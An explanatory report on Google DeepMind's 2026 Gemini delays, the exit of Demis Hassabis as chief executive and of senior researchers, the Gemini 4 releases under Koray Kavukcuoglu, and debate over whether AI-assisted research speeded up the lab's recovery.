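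## The delays of 2026 and the end of Hassabis's time as chief executive

In April 2026, Hassabis told Stebbings that his laboratory was back at the frontier. Its best public model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was then less than seven weeks old. Google did not release another flagship for six months. By then Hassabis had stepped down, and Gemini's three technical leaders, Noam Shazeer, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, had all left or announced they were leaving.

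### The flagship that Google never released

Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference. Pichai told reporters beforehand that staff were already using the model and that it would "roll out to everyone next month", according to eWeek's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Misses June Launch Target*. Google did not release it in June, and Bloomberg reported that the company was using the extra time to improve the model's coding. One person told Bloomberg that Google had refreshed the training data. Google said only that it was testing the model with partners and talking to the American government about model testing.

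The company missed another date in mid-July. On 21 July it released three smaller models: Gemini 3.6 Flash, a cheaper Flash-Lite, and Flash Cyber, which finds and repairs security holes in software. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) reports that Google said that day that 3.5 Pro was still in testing and Gemini 4 was already in pre-training. Hassabis gave up his post fifteen days later, so pre-training of Gemini 4 began while he was still chief executive.

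By mid-August Google would no longer discuss the future of 3.5 Pro, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026). That week it released Gemini 3.7 Flash at half the initial price of its predecessor, which had come out three weeks earlier. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, called this a record pace for the small models. Gemini 4 appeared at the end of September, but 3.5 Pro "never came out" (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*).

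The wait was ordinary by Google's own standards. Developers got Gemini 4 Argon, the first model of the new generation, 236 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 238 days between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It came 329 days after Gemini 3 Pro, a slightly shorter gap than those before the two previous generations. But it was later than Pichai had promised, and Google was slow compared with its rivals, which had sped up.

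Because of the delays, Google fell from first place among developers to sixth or seventh in the nine months to August. That month, Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that Google's strongest model was Gemini 3.6 Flash. It was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on the firm's combined ranking, the Intelligence Index.

Google could have released 3.5 Pro as a preview in June and improved it in public, as it had done with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. A startup would probably have done so. The company has not explained why it held the model back. One possible reason is that Google had meant 3.5 Pro to compete with Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and a preview that scored well below them would have drawn attention to the gap.

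### Why coding ability came to matter

Three Google DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the delays came from giving coding too little priority. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025. The engineer said Google was then preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while competitors were moving ahead on coding and agents.

An agent is a system in which a model works towards a goal over many steps. The model receives a task and a list of tools, and it writes a command. A surrounding program, which developers call a harness, runs the command and sends back the result. The model uses the result to write the next command, until the task is finished. For example, if a user wants three thousand invoices sorted by supplier, a chatbot can explain how to do it, while an agent can write a short program to sort them and fix the program if it fails on scanned invoices.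 The user may never see any code, but the quality of the work depends on how well the model writes it.

Programming is also unusually good training material because a computer can run a program and check whether it gives the right result, which votes on LMArena cannot do. A laboratory can therefore use reinforcement learning on huge numbers of programming tasks without paying people to grade the answers.

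Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from errors will complete a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to 13%. Someone asking a chatbot single questions would hardly notice the difference, yet the more reliable model finishes nearly three times as many of these long tasks.

Anthropic and OpenAI turned their coding tools into products for people who do not program. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, uses the same technology as its programming tool Claude Code, but organises files and drafts documents. Google had similar plans. Logan Kilpatrick, who works on its developer products, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital after I/O that the harness from Antigravity, Google's coding tool, was becoming a layer that connected all the company's products. Those plans relied on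 coding, which was the weakest ability of Google's models. In August, Albergotti wrote that they were about six months behind the frontier on coding, and that customers were using most of the computing power for it.

The engineers' explanation is well supported. Bloomberg's sources gave the same cause for the delay, and a Google spokesperson conceded to Nolan that the company needed to improve at coding and agents. But Google was already working on coding in 2025. It made the Windsurf deal that summer, and in November Gemini 3 Pro came close to Claude at repairing software. The large gap that Hill-Smith saw nine months later was on tests of coding agents, which have to do much more than fix a single fault.

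Some company sources told Axios that low morale was another reason for the delay. It may have contributed, but a laboratory that keeps missing its deadlines is likely to have low morale anyway.

The engineers' account also suggests that the 2024 reorganisation had a drawback. When Pichai put the Gemini app under Hassabis, he made the head of the research laboratory responsible for a chatbot with a vast audience, which gave Hassabis a reason to put chat first. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Altman had the same incentive and a larger chatbot. Altman even postponed some of OpenAI's agents during his code red to improve ChatGPT, and OpenAI still pulled ahead of Google in coding.

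### The departures

Google DeepMind lost several of its best-known researchers during the delay.

| Person | Work at Google | Departure | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noam Shazeer | Technical leader of Gemini | June 2026 | OpenAI |
| John Jumper | Leader of AlphaFold with Hassabis, Nobel laureate | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel | AlphaFold researchers | By early August 2026 | Anthropic |
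| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist, technical leader of Gemini | Announced 5 August 2026 | Discovery Loop |
| Oriol Vinyals | Technical leader of Gemini | Announced 5 August 2026 | Discovery Loop |
| Sanjay Ghemawat | Senior engineer, Dean's long-time collaborator | Announced 5 August 2026 | Discovery Loop |
| Quoc Le | Co-founder of Google Brain | Announced 5 August 2026 | Discovery Loop |

Shazeer and Jumper left Google within one week, and Google lost their expertise to the two companies it was trying to catch. Nolan's sources blamed aggressive recruitment, frustration and the chance to get shares before a stock market listing. Google responded that people regularly move between technology companies.

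Dean, who had worked at Google for 27 years, left with his group on friendlier terms. Google is a founding investor in their company, Discovery Loop, and will supply its cloud computing. Discovery Loop intends to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, which means its charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. Dean told the New York Times that his team might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", which is easier outside a public company.

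Some people doubted that Dean's departure would slow Gemini. The Information reported talk inside Google that he had become less central to the models, and Albergotti noted that he had few direct reports. The departures of Shazeer and Vinyals are harder to dismiss. Of the people who had led Gemini together, only Koray Kavukcuoglu was still at Google, according to The Next Web.

The departures are unlikely to explain why 3.5 Pro missed its June date, because Google had planned to finish the model by then and Shazeer left only that month. They probably made the following weeks harder. Their full effect will take longer to appear, since a new model draws on research done a year or more before its release.

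### The announcement of 5 August

Pichai and Hassabis told employees about the change on Wednesday 5 August, and Google published both notes. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs. He wrote that he was handing over his "day-to-day operational responsibilities" to have "time and space to focus on the big picture". He believed that AGI was close and wanted to influence what came next. He would still advise Pichai on strategy and Kavukcuoglu on models and research, working from a new office in London.

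Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai, and Google did not appoint a new chief executive of the laboratory. He remained Google's chief AI architect, a post Pichai had created for him in 2025, and became responsible for Gemini's development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams.

Neither note mentions the delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro. Pichai praised the Flash models and the Gemini app's growth to more than 950 million monthly users, from about 750 million at the end of 2025. He came closest to acknowledging the delay when he wrote that Google was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve" and had to "accelerate all this work". Hassabis mentioned "great progress" on Gemini 4.

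Alphabet's shares fell about 5% according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, and 4% according to Albergotti and The Information. The figures probably differ because Nolan's article appeared more than an hour before the New York market closed, while Albergotti's came out that evening. Investors learned of Dean's departure the same afternoon, so the fall does not show what they thought of losing Hassabis alone. They also had other worries. Two weeks earlier, Alphabet had reported spending more cash than its business brought in (negative free cash flow) for the first time since it went public in 2004.

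### Why Hassabis gave up the post

Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that Hassabis had chosen to go and that nobody had forced him out. They said he had been passing his work on Gemini and consumer products to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year and found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. Albergotti had interviewed Hassabis in June and found him uninterested in discussing Google's products.

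People who know what an executive is thinking usually hear it from him, so this account is close to Hassabis's own version. It fits what he had been saying for years about science and about his wish to keep AI in the laboratory for longer, as well as the date of Kavukcuoglu's promotion, June 2025. It explains the timing less well. If Hassabis had been preparing to leave for a year, he could have waited until the flagship was out. Announcing his move while the flagship was late made the move look like a dismissal.

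The Next Web emphasised that control of Gemini had moved from London, where Hassabis had run Google's main models, to the company's headquarters in Mountain View when Kavukcuoglu moved there. Three engineers told Nolan that they also saw a transfer of power, and took the lack of a new chief executive to mean that Google was absorbing the laboratory. One called it "a small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis.

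Google disputed this. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained committed to London, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay there, and that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. These assurances may all be accurate, but they do not contradict the main evidence for the engineers' view, which is Kavukcuoglu's address and title. His reporting line is weaker evidence, because Hassabis also reported to Pichai as chief executive.

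Olson described a more dramatic version in Bloomberg, in which people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out and thought that Kavukcuoglu had outmanoeuvred Hassabis. The Next Web repeated the theory, but called it "informed speculation" and noted that Google had not addressed it. No published document or named witness supports it.

The Information wrote that the news "doesn't mean much", because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day while Hassabis served as its public face and scientific visionary. Hassabis himself wrote in his note that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while". In *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, Axios cited a person familiar with the matter who said that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved in recent model releases than Hassabis.

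Many of these explanations can be true together. Hassabis may have wanted to do more science and handed Gemini to a deputy who then moved to California, giving up most of the job before he gave up the title. The claim that Pichai removed him because the flagship was late is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. If Kavukcuoglu had been in charge of daily work on Gemini for a year, he was at least as responsible for 3.5 Pro as Hassabis, yet Pichai promoted him. Google did not connect the change with the delays, and it told Axios that the moves by Hassabis and Dean were unrelated, although it announced them together.

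The year-long handover also affects how much weight to give Hassabis's April interviews. By Albergotti's account, he had been withdrawing from the laboratory's daily management for about eight months when he told Stebbings about its "relentless focus and pace". He was still well placed to describe the merger and the recovery of 2025. He may have known less about progress on the next flagship, but as chief executive he spoke to Pichai every day and almost certainly knew about trouble with it.

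### Gemini 4

In late September, Kavukcuoglu said at a conference that Gemini 4 was close to release, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. Golberg's *Gemini 4 arrive bien plus tôt que prévu* (2026) reports that he confirmed the model had reached post-training.

Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, eight weeks after the change of leadership, and made it available to everyone on 13 October. Kavukcuoglu presented it as a model for coding, office work and defence against cyberattacks, which shows how far the laboratory's priorities had moved since its contest with ChatGPT. In Google's own tests it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several measures of coding and office work. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg reported that some employees who had tried Argon were disappointed. Google called that inaccurate, and Tulsee Doshi, who runs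 Gemini's products, told Mills that many staff relied on the model for their hardest problems.

Three more models followed: Carbon on 28 October, Hydrogen in mid-November and Neon on 18 November. 羅 (2026) explains in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* that Carbon is for difficult problems that take long reasoning, Hydrogen is for quick everyday tasks, and Neon falls between them in ability and price. 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026) presents the release of four models in seven weeks as a marked acceleration. It was faster than the release of four Flash models in 106 days. But the four new models all belong to one generation, and a laboratory can produce several versions from the same research much more quickly than a new generation.

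Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in late October, but on 17 November Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, leaving Google third at best. Gemini 3 had also led for only a few weeks the year before. The leading developers now overtake one another so often that first place is weak evidence of a lead lasting more than a month. Google's rise from sixth or seventh to the top three since August is a better measure of its recovery.

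Gemini 4's clearest improvement over its predecessor was that it made up facts less often. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis measured how often each model guessed, rather than admitting that it did not know, on factual questions it could not answer correctly. Argon guessed on 4% of them and Carbon on 11%, compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

There are also signs of demand from programmers. After Neon's release, customers of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, spent more on Google's models than on OpenAI's, according to 商傳媒. The comparison is encouraging for Google but narrow, because heavy users of OpenAI's models can buy from OpenAI directly. Kavukcuoglu said that Neon had set records for daily use in Antigravity and the Gemini app, but gave no numbers.

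Google also benefited from a rival's difficulties, as it had in 2025. Mills reports that OpenAI had recently scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security problems.

### Whether AI speeded up the recovery

Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was a major factor in Gemini's recent gains and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

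The month before, Google DeepMind had reported that AI had not significantly sped up the laboratory's own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes an internal index of model capability that had been rising steadily. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to increases in compute and organisational investment.

The laboratory reached this conclusion although AI wrote more than 75% of its production code. The share of code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of all changes. Researchers must also decide what to try, wait for chips, run experiments and interpret the results, and faster coding does little to speed up these tasks. If coding takes up 30% of a research project and AI makes that part five times as fast, the whole project still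 takes 76% of the original time.

AI had also begun to take over some of those tasks. Kavukcuoglu said on the laboratory's podcast in November that AI agents controlled part of its compute and used it to run experiments for the next Gemini model (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*). He added that full recursive self-improvement was still far away. The laboratory has not disclosed how much compute the agents control or which experiments they may run.

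The disagreement is partly about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Jasjeet Sekhon, the laboratory's chief strategy officer, told a conference in Berkeley at the start of August that the technology was far from true recursive self-improvement, in which a model redesigns itself and builds a new one. He regarded the help that models already provide as a precursor, and compared it to using steam engines to manufacture the next steam engines, according to 鲍, in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. Kavukcuoglu seems to have used the term for this more limited help. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, points out that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

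The October report is still the better evidence for Argon, because it is based on measurements, while the published summaries of the interview contain no figure for the time AI saved. Kavukcuoglu could be right about Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, which came out later. He also had a reason to be optimistic. Alphabet had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to as much as $205 billion, and Sekhon had said that recursive self-improvement was the central argument for such spending across the industry, since AI revenue did not yet justify it.

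### Credit for the recovery

Google recovered after Hassabis had left the post, but much of the work behind Gemini 4 came earlier. The model was in pre-training by 21 July. Before starting such a run, a laboratory has to settle the model's design, prepare the data, test its choices at smaller sizes and reserve thousands of chips. Google DeepMind did all of that while Hassabis was chief executive. The eight weeks between 5 August and 30 September were too short to plan, train and test a frontier model from scratch.

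Those weeks still mattered because much of post-training took place in them, and a laboratory can improve a model's coding a lot at that stage by setting it tasks that a computer can check. Google also gave up on 3.5 Pro, at least in practice, and prepared to release Gemini 4 in several versions. Kavukcuoglu deserves credit for this. But if he was already running daily work on Gemini before August, he also shares the blame for the delay. In that case, comparing the laboratory before and after August reveals little about him or Hassabis, because Kavukcuoglu largely ran the work in both periods.

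Pichai did not undo the merger or move the chatbot back to another division. Kavukcuoglu took over the combination of research, models, app and developer tools that Hassabis had assembled in 2023 and 2024, and within three months the laboratory returned to the top of the Intelligence Index. This counts against the view that the merged laboratory caused the trouble. It is weaker evidence that the merger was necessary, because the same organisation produced both the delay and the recovery. The differences between the two periods were the priority given to coding and, by the laboratory's own account, the amount of compute and organisational effort.

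The delay also showed the risk of no longer having a second laboratory. In early 2022, while Google Brain was working on PaLM, DeepMind presented AlphaCode, which wrote programs for coding competitions. By 2025 Google had one main family of models, so when its builders underrated coding agents, Search, Cloud and Android had no second Google model to use. OpenAI and Anthropic also concentrated on one main family each and chose better, so concentration did not cause Google's mistake, but it made the consequences worse.

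The generation after Gemini 4 will be a clearer test, because Google DeepMind will have to design it without Hassabis in charge and without Shazeer, Dean or Vinyals.
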